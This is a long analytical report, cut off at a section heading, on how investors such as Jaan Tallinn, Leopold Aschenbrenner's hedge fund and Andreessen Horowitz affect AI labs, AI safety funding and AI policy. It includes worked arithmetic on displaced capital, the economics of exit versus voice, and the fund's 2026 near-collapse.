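Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for an early design for digital money, was also invited to invest in Anthropic's first round. He declined because he didn't want to signal that starting another lab was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough. He also thought investing would add to the risk of extinction, and he expected owning shares to bias what he thought and said about the company.

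Dai suspected that Anthropic had invited people known for worrying about AI to invest because it wanted their implicit endorsement. He also considered that it might want them to hold it to account. But as he remembered it, small investors would have owned their shares through a separate entity, and its manager, who wasn't known for concern about AI risk, would have cast all the votes. Anthropic said that start-ups commonly do this. Dai agreed, but pointed out that the manager could have let each investor decide how to vote.

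Tallinn called the criticism fair under functional decision theory, which holds that people should choose as though they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. A venture firm can easily replace Tallinn if he alone declines to invest, but the gap is larger if every funder with similar worries declines. Tallinn acknowledged that his policy had in practice coincided with those of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute.

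Tallinn had conceded this version of Dai's argument, but Dai didn't accept it himself. He thinks people's decisions are rarely linked closely enough for the theory to apply, and he said he relied on common-sense ethics and ordinary game theory. The concern about group behaviour doesn't depend on an unusual decision theory, though, because funders who know each other and take advice from the same people can agree to stay out. One critic told Tallinn that they should have done so in 2021.

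Tallinn also agreed that an investment can look like approval. This had made him hesitate at the time, and he had discussed it with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But when he imagined a world in which he had declined to invest, he did not see it "being obviously better".

Another participant suggested that Dai could have invested and said publicly that he wasn't endorsing the company. A critic of the investors answered that companies shut outspoken shareholders out of later funding rounds, and that anyone who owns part of a lab loses money by supporting regulation that would lower the lab's value. During the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic did ask at least one investor to stay quiet.

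Tallinn criticised Anthropic by name in 2023, spent a week at the UN General Assembly in 2026 warning that AI could end humanity, and has called for a halt to further model training, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka kontrol altına alınmazsa birkaç yıl içinde insanlığın sonu gelebilir*. An owner can evidently speak against a lab's interests. But Tallinn was already rich and had been giving such warnings for a decade before Anthropic existed, while a fund manager who needs a place in the next funding round has much more to lose by speaking out.

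### How much of the money others would have supplied

Displacement is the share of an investor's money that others would have supplied if that investor had stayed out. If it is close to 100%, the investment barely changes how much the lab has to spend. Tallinn is sure displacement was high in 2021. He argues that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, that several other groups leaving OpenAI got venture capital from the start, and that Anthropic could have raised as much without him, perhaps at a higher valuation. In his view, its founders didn't want investors' desire for profit to shape the company's early strategy.

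Anthropic's funding history gives some reason for doubt. Singh reports in *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains* that individuals dominated the early rounds, many of them associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and time available. No venture firm led a round until Spark Capital did in 2023. Spark partner Yasmin Razavi urged the firm to invest, while several other firms were more interested in OpenAI. Iconiq, which led a $13 billion round in 2025, had earlier declined to invest in Anthropic.

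This history suggests that fewer venture firms may have wanted the shares in 2021 than Tallinn assumes, but it is inconclusive, because founders who were avoiding venture capital wouldn't have asked many firms for it. A venture firm might also have supplied the same $124 million but insisted on a board seat or a faster route to revenue. In that case, Tallinn's money gave the founders more freedom but didn't increase the amount they raised.

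By 2026, displacement was almost certainly high. More than 300 investors had backed Anthropic by the time it listed, according to PitchBook data that Singh cites. Anthropic increased the number of shares on offer from 825 million to about 980 million and still sold them at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78 (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). A worried investor who withdrew an order that week would have made no visible difference.

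A lab can replace money more easily than the endorsement of people concerned about safety. Critics say that many of Anthropic's talented early employees joined because such people seemed to approve of the company, and that those employees account for a large part of its value. Prominent people in the field recommended that engineers apply there. Tallinn finds it plausible that pointing to "aligned" investors helped with recruiting at first, but he isn't sure it did. The founders had their own reputations, and a researcher might have followed Amodei from OpenAI without asking who the investors were. Interviews with the first few dozen employees would be better evidence than either side has offered.

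### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much depends on displacement. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe Tallinn's actual stake, whose size isn't public.

Suppose an investor puts $100 million into a lab, and others would have supplied $90 million of that anyway. The lab then has $10 million more than it would have had. The stake grows to 20 times the investment, or $2 billion, while the same money invested elsewhere would have doubled to $200 million. If the investor gives half of the proceeds to safety work either way, safety work receives $1 billion instead of $100 million, a gain of $900 million.

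The investor has added $10 million to the lab and $900 million to safety work. The two effects cancel out if a dollar of extra lab capital does as much harm as $90 of giving does good. If lab capital does less harm than that, investing was the better choice. In general, the break-even figure is

B = g(R − r) / (1 − d)

where g is the share of the proceeds given away, R is the multiple the lab stake returns, r is the multiple available elsewhere, and d is the displaced share.

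| Share displaced | Extra capital for the lab | Extra giving | Break-even: giving needed to offset $1 of lab capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $1m | $900m | $900 |
| 90% | $10m | $900m | $90 |
| 50% | $50m | $900m | $18 |
| None | $100m | $900m | $9 |

The result is just as sensitive to the return. An investor can't know that a start-up will return 20 times the money. If there is a one in ten chance of that and the stake otherwise becomes worthless, the average return is twice the investment, the same as investing elsewhere. The expected extra giving is then zero, and investing is a mistake if lab capital does any harm.

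Anthropic's value rose more than 3,000-fold between Tallinn's round and its listing. Even if later share issues cut an early stake by two thirds, each dollar would have become about $1,000. But people familiar with the investment told CNBC that he hadn't expected it to be profitable, according to NDTV Profit. If so, the money he can now give away is mostly good luck, and his 2021 decision has to be judged on displacement and access.

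The calculation leaves out endorsement, silence and delay. Suppose the investor's reputation helps the lab hire people it would otherwise have spent $20 million to attract. The lab is then $30 million better off instead of $10 million, and the break-even figure falls from $90 to $30. Suppose instead that the investor stops criticising the lab, and that its warnings would have done as much good as $300 million of grants. The net benefit then drops to $600 million, and the break-even figure falls from $90 to $60.

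Delay may be the largest omission for people who expect powerful AI soon. Tallinn acknowledged that he can't easily sell his shares, that this limits his giving, and that his policy "does not work too well" if very little time remains. His published donations include about $170 million for AI safety, while ERR cites an estimate of $12 billion for his fortune. He said in 2025 that about half of his giving didn't appear on one widely used list of his grants, so public totals may be too low. If he owned more than 0.5% of Anthropic when it listed, he may have to wait up to a year before he can sell most of his stake. Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?* notes that his eventual gain also depends on dilution and on whether he has already sold shares.

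The example also assumes that the displaced $90 million does no harm elsewhere. A venture firm that loses its place in one lab's funding round might buy shares in a rival, so the industry could gain more than the $10 million. The displaced investor would also have earned a profit, which it might have spent on another AI company.

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about whether funding a lab does good or harm. Someone who thinks Anthropic pushes its competitors to be more careful may see an extra dollar for it as good, which leaves no harm to offset. Someone who thinks it turned a two-way race into a three-way one may see the dollars in the first $124 million as far more harmful than average, because they helped the company start. Uncertainty about whether a venture does more good than harm is called sign uncertainty. Tallinn says it comes up repeatedly among the advisers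 who help direct his grants, though he thinks most venture investors hardly ever consider it.

### Staying in or staying out

Economists have studied a similar question about polluting companies. A shareholder who dislikes what a company does can refuse to own its shares (exit) or keep them and push for change (voice). In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales found that voice usually works better in competitive markets.

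Their argument turns on who bears the cost. Suppose a company could spend $1 billion on a change that would save other people from $3 billion of harm. A shareholder with a millionth of the company would lose $1,000 if it made the change, while everyone else would gain about $2 billion after costs. A shareholder whose vote could decide the matter would therefore vote yes even if they cared about other people only a tiny fraction as much as about themselves. In simplified form, they vote yes if

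λ(B − C) > sC

where λ is the weight they give to other people's welfare, B is the harm avoided, C is the company's cost and s is their share of the company. Here λ needs to be only half a millionth. If most shareholders are small, diversified and slightly altruistic, the vote passes.

Selling the shares also costs the shareholder something and achieves much less. The company makes the change only if the sale lowers the share price enough to cost the company more than $1 billion. The buyer may also care less about the harm and vote against the change.

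In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated how much a company's cost of capital rises when ethical investors avoid its stock. Other investors must then hold more of the stock than they would like, and they want a higher return for the extra risk. The extra risk and return are small if the stock moves much like the rest of the market. The effect also depends on how much money ethical investors control and how much of the market they avoid. Berk and van Binsbergen found that at present levels the effect was too small to change companies' investment decisions. To raise the cost of capital by more than one percentage point, ethical investors would have to own over 80% of all investable wealth. Berk and van Binsbergen concluded that these investors should buy shares and use their votes.

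Their finding about exit applies less well to Anthropic in 2021 than to a lab whose funding rounds attract more money than it wants. Anthropic was raising a private round from a handful of possible backers, not selling shares in a large liquid market, so a few refusals could have delayed the company or made it accept worse terms. Dai's decision to stay out was therefore more likely to matter than the same decision would have been in 2026, although he was one small investor among many.

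The argument for voice applies poorly to labs at any date, because it depends on shareholders being able to win a vote, and Anthropic's outside shareholders can't. An outsider who spent about $20 billion at the listing price could have matched the roughly 240 million ordinary shares that Financial Express lists for each founder, but would have got only 1.6% of the vote.

Early backers also differ from the small, diversified shareholders in the theory. Someone who owned 10% of the company in the example above would lose $100 million from the safer policy, so they would vote for it only if they weighed other people's welfare at about 5% of their own or more. A larger stake therefore brings more votes but also a stronger financial reason to vote against the safer policy. Shareholders would also have to agree on which policy is safer, and people who fear catastrophe often disagree about that.

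An investor deciding today would hardly affect Anthropic's budget or policies by buying or refusing its shares. This weakens both the case for investing to gain access and the case for refusing so as not to fund something dangerous. The investor still has to weigh the money they could give away against how owning the shares might affect their judgement and what others think they approve of.

### Grants, non-voting shares and safety funds

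A donor can sometimes get a vote on a lab's board for less money than a shareholder can. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI's founders and backers had already pledged $1 billion, so the lab's existence didn't depend on the grant. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money.

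Karnofsky's vote on OpenAI's board counted as much as any other director's, while Microsoft later invested far more and got no vote. Because a grant brings no shares, Open Philanthropy had no profit to gain from a hasty release, though Karnofsky did have personal ties to people at the lab. Without shares, Open Philanthropy also had no proceeds to spend on safety when OpenAI became valuable.

It's hard for outsiders to know what Karnofsky changed or prevented while he held the seat. He held it until 2021, and in that time OpenAI built GPT-2 and GPT-3 and created its profit-making arm. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, became a director later that year and in 2023 voted to dismiss Altman, who soon returned. Few labs would now offer a board seat for $30 million, and a donor who wanted one would need to find a lab at as early a stage as OpenAI was then.

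Sam Bankman-Fried gained no control over Anthropic by investing in it through FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he owned and ran. He was a sympathetic backer and a prominent donor to effective altruist causes, and in 2022 he led Anthropic's $580 million funding round. FTX supplied $500 million of it, several times what Anthropic had raised in its first round, and received non-voting shares.

FTX collapsed that November, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The shares passed to administrators, who sold most of them for the $884 million mentioned earlier and the rest for about $452 million. The largest buyer was a fund owned by Abu Dhabi. The administrators' duty was to repay FTX's creditors, so the proceeds went to them rather than to safety research. An investor displaces "money that doesn't care" only while they keep the shares, and a bankruptcy, divorce or inheritance can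 pass the shares to someone with different aims. These shares carried no vote, so the sale at least gave the buyers no power over Anthropic.

Tallinn has also paid a company directly for safety work. Between 2018 and 2020 he gave cryptocurrency then worth about $750,000 to Faculty, a London AI company in which Metaplanet owned just under 9%. Kahn reports that the gift helped Faculty hire several safety specialists. A gift for a stated purpose has a more definite result than money added to a company's general budget. But Faculty may have planned to hire some of those people anyway, in which case the gift freed Faculty's own money for other uses. A donor can reduce that problem by paying for work the company has already refused to fund.

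Some venture funds avoid frontier labs and look for companies that sell safety tools or research. Juniper Ventures and Mythos Ventures joined a $7 million round in 2024 for Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models. In 2025 Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up programme Y Combinator, launched the Safe AI Fund, which planned to invest $100,000 at a time. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, left the company and started a firm to back safety research and start-ups.

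These investments are tiny compared with a lab's funding round, which is an advantage. At a company with ten employees, $100,000 can pay for months of work that might not otherwise happen, and an investor's advice is more likely to matter. The money also does less to speed up the race between labs. But the funds need companies with paying customers, and much safety research has none. Some safety products also make AI more useful or easier to sell, so the companies that buy them may deploy it sooner.

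It is too early to judge the returns, because a fund that started in 2025 may not finish selling its stakes until the mid-2030s. A company that succeeds can also attract the ordinary investors that such funds were meant to make unnecessary. Goodfire raised another $50 million in 2025 in a round led by Menlo Ventures, which had already invested heavily in Anthropic. Anthropic also bought a stake in that round, so it now owns part of a company whose tools could be used to check Anthropic's models.

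## What influence did the Situational Awareness fund gain for its founder?

Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund made him one of the most closely watched investors in AI, but there is little evidence that it gave him influence over governments or labs. Officials and technology executives were already reading his essay on AI when the fund was new, and he had met several of his most useful contacts before he wrote it.

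### From OpenAI to a hedge fund

Aschenbrenner, who is German, graduated top of his class from Columbia University at 19. He worked for Sam Bankman-Fried's charity, the FTX Future Fund, until FTX collapsed. In 2023 he joined an OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, saying he had leaked internal information. He said he had shared a planning document about safety and security with three outside researchers, which he called normal at the company. He thought the real reason was a memo warning that foreign actors could steal OpenAI's secrets. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal, according to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025).

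Two months later he published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*. He argued that AI had improved steadily as labs used more data and computing power, and that if the trend held, artificial general intelligence (AGI) was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he expected superintelligence soon afterwards, once AI systems took over AI research. He wanted the US government to take charge of the effort and keep the labs' secrets from China. He thought a secure lead would give the United States time to make the technology safe.

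Aschenbrenner started Situational Awareness LP at about the same time. Its first backers were Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. They invested $225 million, according to Notes from the Circus' *Situational Awareness* (2026), a commentary on the fund. Carl Shulman, a forecaster well known among AI safety researchers, became director of research. Aschenbrenner launched the fund so soon after OpenAI dismissed him that some former colleagues suspected he had been preparing it while he still worked there.

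### What the fund bought, and why it was a hedge fund

On the day the essay came out, Aschenbrenner told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI was "an industrial process" in which each new model would need a larger data centre, then new power plants and eventually new chip factories. The fund bought shares in companies that would supply them. Its early holdings included the chip makers Intel and Broadcom, the power company Vistra, and the former bitcoin miner Core Scientific. It later bet heavily on the memory-chip makers SanDisk and SK Hynix and the data-centre company CoreWeave.

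The fund also shorted software companies, meaning it borrowed their shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back for less. The Free Press reports that these companies included Salesforce and Intuit, and that Aschenbrenner expected AI models to destroy much of the software business.

One of the fund's investors asked its founder why he hadn't started a venture firm. He answered that AGI would affect the whole economy, so an investor could fully profit from it only in the most liquid markets. Unlike a venture firm, a hedge fund can buy billions of dollars of listed shares without anyone's permission, borrow against them, and sell them the next day. But it usually doesn't get the board seats and vetoes that venture investors negotiate.

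Aschenbrenner's friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, gave Goldman another reason for the fund. He called it a "theory of change", in which Aschenbrenner would get people in finance to take his forecasts seriously by betting his own money on them. A spokesperson said that Aschenbrenner had almost all his net worth in the fund.

### How much money it managed

Reports from 2026 put the fund's size anywhere from $1.5 billion to $45 billion. The fund did grow very fast, but some of the confusion comes from its 13F filings, the quarterly lists of holdings that large US investment managers must send to the market regulator. These lists cover US-listed shares and some options, but leave out short sales, most foreign shares, private stakes and debts.

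A 13F also lists options at the value of the shares they refer to, not at the price the fund paid for them. Suppose a fund pays $5 million for put options, which give it the right to sell a million shares at a fixed price. If the shares trade at $100, the filing shows a $100 million position.

The fund's filing for 31 March 2026 listed $13.68 billion of positions, according to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness unwinds hedge fund with up to $24B*. Of that, $8.46 billion was put options on chip and technology stocks. Arkolith, a website that tracks such filings, counted only $3.9 billion of shares. Arkolith describes the puts as a bet on falling prices, but the fund may have bought them to insure its other holdings. The fund made very large gains over the next three months while chip stocks soared, so a fall in chip stocks can't have been its main bet.

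The best measure of size is net asset value, which is what a fund owns minus what it owes. Newcomer's *The Abrupt Fall of Situational Awareness Is a Warning Sign* says that this reportedly reached $45 billion at its height. The main figures are:

| Figure | Date | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $225m | 2024 | Money from the first backers | Notes from the Circus |
| Over $1.5bn | October 2025 | Assets managed | Goldman |
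| $13.68bn | 31 March 2026 | Reported positions, with options at the value of the underlying shares | Hindustan Times |
| $20bn to $24bn | Before the July 2026 sale | Assets managed | Hindustan Times |
| $45bn | Peak, 2026 | Net asset value | Newcomer |

The estimate of $20 billion to $24 billion may have been out of date by July. The fund had gained 270% for the year by the end of May, according to The Business Times' *Rise and fall of Situational Awareness*, and 439% by the end of June. Those figures imply a gain of about 46% in June, which would have turned $24 billion into $35 billion. Deposits could account for some of the rest.

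Later investors supplied much of the money the fund managed. Notes from the Circus reports that the fund returned 1,551% from its launch to June 2026. At that rate, the first $225 million would have grown to about $3.7 billion. If the $45 billion figure is right, more than nine-tenths of the fund at its peak was money added later and the gains on it.

### How the fund nearly collapsed

By July 2026 the fund was borrowing three to four dollars for every dollar of its own, according to *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Borrowing that much can force a fund to sell while prices are falling. Suppose a fund has $1 of its own and borrows $3 to buy $4 of stock. If the stock falls by 10%, the fund holds $3.60 of stock and still owes $3, so only 60 cents is its own. To get back to four dollars of stock for each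 dollar of its own, it must sell a third of its stock, leaving $2.40. If the stock falls by 25% before the fund can sell, it has nothing left after its debt.

Investors had begun to doubt that spending on AI infrastructure would pay off. Nebius, SanDisk, Micron and CoreWeave all fell by more than 35% during the month, while shares in software companies that the fund had sold short, such as Adobe, rose. Banks demanded more collateral from the fund, which sold stock to raise it, pushing prices down further. Rival traders had worked out what the fund owned and bet against those shares.

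On 24 July Aschenbrenner told his investors that the fall had created some of the best opportunities since early 2025, and invited them to add money on 1 August. By 29 July he was trying to sell part of the fund's stake in Anthropic overnight. *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount* (Dina, 2026) reports that he offered it to Sequoia, Greenoaks and two other firms at that discount, with a 12-hour deadline. Despite that headline, Roytburg reports that the deal fell through and the fund kept the stake.

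Before the market opened on Thursday, the hedge fund Citadel bought most of the fund's listed portfolio for over 10% less than its market value. Aschenbrenner used the money to repay his lenders. In a letter that day, he told investors that the fund had lost 67% in July but was still up 80% for the year (Sen and Saini, 2026). He compared the episode to a bank run. Financial Express' *‘Very expensive scars’* reports that the firm had closed all its short positions and no longer owed lenders anything.

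Dina puts the July loss at roughly $30 billion, and most reports say about $10 billion was left. Those figures don't quite match, because a 67% loss would have reduced $45 billion to about $15 billion. The percentages are more consistent. A $100 investment made at the start of January would have grown to $539 by the end of June, then fallen to about $180 a month later. If the $100 had been invested at the end of June, only $33 would have been left.

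Technology investors were more forgiving than Wall Street. According to Hedgeweek's *Silicon Valley investors still backing Aschenbrenner despite hedge fund turmoil*, some were trying to put new money in within days, but the fund was not accepting any. Barclays had already refused the fund as a client because it was so concentrated in one sector. In August the Securities and Exchange Commission sent subpoenas to banks about the fund's trading. Parmar, Doherty and White (2026), in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*, caution that such an inquiry can end without action and doesn't necessarily mean the fund is the target.

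By November Aschenbrenner was discussing a relaunch with banks and investors, including a return to borrowing. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reports that the firm was looking for a chief risk officer and had grown from eight employees in June to about 30. So at its peak, the firm managed tens of billions of dollars with roughly eight employees.

### Did officials act on the essay?

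Goldman reports that policymakers and national security officials shared the essay, and that Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, praised it on social media. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whose time at OpenAI overlapped with Aschenbrenner's, thought a general or security official might read it and decide to act. Aschenbrenner was also meeting policymakers privately by October 2025.

This shows that people in government read the essay, but not that it changed what the government did. Goldman doesn't identify a law, an order or a budget that officials based on it. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, so the idea of a technological contest was well established before Aschenbrenner wrote. A governance expert told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had taken what was already common wisdom inside the labs and packaged it well. If that's right, he may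 have spread the idea to more people in Washington without being its source. Memos or testimony from officials who cited the essay when making a decision would be better evidence that it affected policy.

The essay found its first readers before the fund had any results, so the fund's success could not have attracted them. The returns may have helped the founder get meetings later, but so may the accuracy of some of his forecasts. The two effects are hard to separate because the returns depended partly on the forecasts.

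### Did the fund bring more money into AI infrastructure?

The fund put billions of dollars into shares of infrastructure companies, but much less of that money reached the companies. When a fund buys listed shares, the money normally goes to the shareholder who sold them. The company benefits only indirectly, if the purchase raises the share price and the company then issues new stock. To raise $1 billion, for example, a company must issue 20 million shares at $50 each, but only about 18 million at $55.

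Other investors copied the fund, which could have increased its effect on prices. The Business Times says that investors studied its quarterly filings for clues about the next big AI trade. In *New Situational Awareness LP 13F filing* (2026), the newsletter Situational Awareness LP 13F tracker offered readers a calculator for approximating the fund's portfolio. When the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, AI shares fell sharply. Graham Duncan, an adviser to the fund, told Goldman that a major technology fund held on to its shares after one of its analysts said, "Leopold says it's fine". Duncan has a stake in the fund's reputation, but his story is a specific claim that the founder affected another investor's decision.

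The fund was most likely to have influence at small companies. At the end of September it owned $441 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power, according to Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026). The filing doesn't show whether the fund bought those shares from SharonAI or from other shareholders. SharonAI's share price then fell by 58% in October, so any help the fund gave it in raising money could have been brief.

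The fund supplied money directly to Anthropic by joining its May 2026 round. Shortly before Anthropic's listing, Hedgeweek put the fund's stake at about $5 billion. Even if the fund paid that much in May, it supplied less than 8% of the $65 billion Anthropic raised, and other investors would almost certainly have supplied the money if the fund had not.

### Access to the labs

Aschenbrenner hosted happy hours for researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic and talked privately with the heads of technology companies. Running a large fund presumably made some of them more willing to see him, but several of his connections predate the fund. He met Patrick Collison in 2021, and Friedman got to know him after reading one of his blog posts in 2023. He met Avital Balwit, now chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, when both worked at the FTX Future Fund, and they married just after the July crisis.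 Their marriage creates a conflict of interest because the fund owns Anthropic shares, but it isn't evidence that investing gave him access.

He had worked with OpenAI's researchers, lived with Douglas and written for a magazine that Stripe paid for. These connections helped him raise the fund.

The stake in Anthropic gave Aschenbrenner little power over the company. At the May valuation of $965 billion, $5 billion of shares was about 0.5% of Anthropic, and the stake came with no board seat. During the crisis, Anthropic had more power over the fund, because it could refuse transfers of its privately held shares. Dina reports that when Aschenbrenner most needed buyers, he could therefore offer the stake only to firms that already owned Anthropic stock.

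After the fund collapsed in July, Aschenbrenner's standing suffered among Wall Street's banks, and JPMorgan withdrew its loans. In Silicon Valley, however, Pat Grady of Sequoia said he expected Aschenbrenner to remain important for years. This is some evidence that people in technology valued his forecasts and relationships more than the amount he managed. The evidence is limited because the fund was still well up for the year and Sequoia's partners were themselves heavily invested in AI.

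### Chana Messinger's case against the fund

When Aschenbrenner was setting up the fund, Chana Messinger, who has worked for effective altruist organisations, published a short critique of the idea. She expected the essay's influence on governments to matter more than the fund, though she said she had read only parts of the essay. Her main worry was that Aschenbrenner and his investors would make more money if AI advanced faster, which would give them a reason to want faster progress even if that made AI less safe. She counted it in his favour that he had given up his OpenAI shares rather than sign a restrictive agreement when he left.

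The July crisis showed that Aschenbrenner's financial interest was stronger than she could have known. A government-ordered pause in training large models would probably cut demand for chips and data centres. An investor without debts would lose money, but a fund that had borrowed three times its own capital could be wiped out. In the first half of 2026, Aschenbrenner therefore had a strong reason to oppose a pause. It doesn't follow that he changed his views to suit the fund. He published his main views before the fund had any holdings to protect, although he may already have been planning to start it.

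Messinger also feared that the fund would intensify the race between the United States and China while cooperation was still possible. Her view softened as she learned more about the founder's reasoning, because he wanted a comfortable lead to avoid a reckless race. Aaronson worried that officials would take up the essay's call to beat China and ignore the rest of it. He named the investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks among the supporters of going faster who were gaining influence in Washington. Officials could use the essay this way whether or not its author owned any shares, so Aaronson's objection is mostly to the essay rather than to the fund.

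Her third concern was that backers such as Patrick Collison seemed more interested in economic and technological progress than in the dangers of AI. The Collisons stayed close to the firm and spent hours at its offices on the night of the Citadel sale, but there is no public sign that they shaped what Aschenbrenner said about risk. In July the pressure came from banks that wanted their money back.

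Messinger saw two ways the fund could do good. AI safety depended on a few large donors, and Aschenbrenner might become another. Aschenbrenner also planned to run something like a think tank alongside the fund, and the think tank's work might be better informed because it was close to the industry.

Neither benefit is visible yet. Neither Goldman's long profile nor the reports on the July crisis mention any gift to safety research from Aschenbrenner or the fund. He may have given privately or may intend to give later. Nearly all his wealth was in the fund, so he would probably have had to withdraw money to make a large donation. The July loss would have cut the value of whatever he still had there by two thirds.

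Shulman and Aschenbrenner seem to have used their knowledge of AI well as investors. They had been following DeepSeek before its release caused a panic, and they bought while others sold. But they have shared most of their analysis with paying investors. In the fund's third-quarter letter, Aschenbrenner predicted "a civilization of alien geniuses" by 2028 unless governments banned AI, and said that 2027 might be the last year that felt normal, according to am730's *「AI股神」旗下基金據報第三季蝕65% 首9月回報率近九成*. He also called the fund's current opportunities the best of its lifetime. Officials who want to use his forecasts have to consider that he also uses them to attract and keep investors, and that he is considering raising more outside money in 2027.

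## How do investors shape public debate and policy on AI risk?

Investors write essays, record podcasts, lobby officials, fund election campaigns and sometimes take government jobs. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has used all of these methods. Along with many allies, it campaigned against a California AI safety bill that failed in 2024, and its founders put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 midterm elections. There is little evidence that the campaign money has changed a law.

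### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded a16z, publish their political views on the firm's website and discuss them on its podcasts. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argued that technology is the only lasting source of economic growth and that people should deliberately speed up its development. He wrote that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and war, and that slowing it down would therefore cause deaths, which he called "a form of murder". He also listed "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the names for what he described as a sixty-year campaign to demoralize society.

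Andreessen is right that people could die because AI is delayed, but he left out the deaths a delay might prevent. Suppose AI would save 10 million lives a year, and a pause would postpone that benefit by one year. In a world of 8 billion people, the pause would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 10% would favor the pause if they thought it would remove more than an eightieth of the risk, while someone who puts it near zero would reject the pause. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how large the risk is and whether a pause would reduce it. Andreessen had argued in an essay a few months earlier that AI won't want to kill anyone because it isn't alive. That doesn't address the worry that a system could do harm by pursuing a badly chosen goal, which it could do without being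 alive.

Andreessen also cited the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their technology creates. Andreessen concluded that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. However, an average from past technologies doesn't show how much harm a new one might do, and 2% of a very large sum is still a strong reason for an investor to want fast progress.

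A standard notice below the manifesto identifies a16z's management company as a registered investment adviser and links to a list of its investments. Readers have to open the list to see which AI companies the firm partly owns. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reported that people shared the manifesto widely, but argued that its more extreme passages undermined it. The firm was still promoting the manifesto in January 2026, when it reissued a podcast in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) answered questions about it.

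### The State of AI Report

Air Street Capital, a London venture firm founded by Nathan Benaich, has published the *State of AI Report* every year since 2018. It is a long slide deck that reviews the past year in AI. It covers research, industry and politics, has had a chapter on safety since 2022, and ends with predictions that the writers grade a year later. The writers disclose that they invest in some of the companies whose work they cite, and say where to find the list.

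The report also advertises the firm to founders and limited partners, and investors decide what goes into it. In 2022 the report predicted that more than $100 million would go to organisations dedicated to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. A year later it marked the prediction correct, citing Anthropic's latest funding. Anthropic does alignment research, but it also trains and sells frontier models, so a stricter grader might have disagreed. Readers can at least judge the grade for themselves, because the report publishes the prediction and the reason for the grade.

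Ian Hogarth, an investor who co-wrote the early editions of the State of AI Report, gained direct influence on policy. In April 2023 he published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". Two months later the British government chose him to lead the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. He was already well known in the field, so the essay may not have got him the job, but his appointment shows that officials also listen to investors who want more caution.

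### Little Tech

In December 2023 Horowitz announced that a16z would start funding political candidates. He promised that every penny would go to support like-minded candidates or oppose those who wanted to "kill America's advanced technological future". According to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz to Back Pro-Tech Political Candidates* (2023), he said start-ups needed a voice because large technology companies cared more about protecting their monopolies.

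In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) developed this into a political programme for start-ups, which they call "Little Tech". They argued that large companies lobby for complicated rules because they can afford to comply with them and new competitors can't, a problem that economists call regulatory capture. They said their firm would support politicians who backed start-ups and oppose those who didn't, regardless of their party or other views. Eleven days later, on the podcast *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), they said they would support Donald Trump for president. Fortune (2024) reported that other partners were also considering donations.

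Regulatory capture is a real problem, and fixed compliance costs are harder for small companies to bear. But a16z's founders have interests beyond small companies. The firm holds a large stake in OpenAI, according to Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), and OpenAI is now an incumbent. The firm's early political spending also had little to do with AI. Karpf (2024), a critic of the agenda, wrote that a16z had given nearly $50 million to political committees by July 2024, most of it to Fairshake, which campaigns for the cryptocurrency industry.

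The firm also lobbies Congress and federal agencies. It spent $950,000 on lobbying in 2023 and $1.8 million in 2024, according to TechCrunch's *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out*. In the part of 2025 that TechCrunch examined, a16z spent slightly more than the venture capital industry's trade association and about twelve times as much as Sequoia. These sums are small for a firm that manages tens of billions of dollars, so other venture firms could easily match them if they thought it worthwhile.

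Some investors have joined the government. Sriram Krishnan left a16z and became a White House adviser on AI. David Sacks, another venture investor, became Trump's main AI adviser while still holding stakes in technology companies. In November 2025 Sacks warned that a "reversal" in AI investment could cause a recession, as Weigel (2025) reported in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. AI companies were spending enough by then to make that plausible, but the warning is an argument against a sudden collapse in spending, which most safety rules would not cause.

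### California's SB 1047

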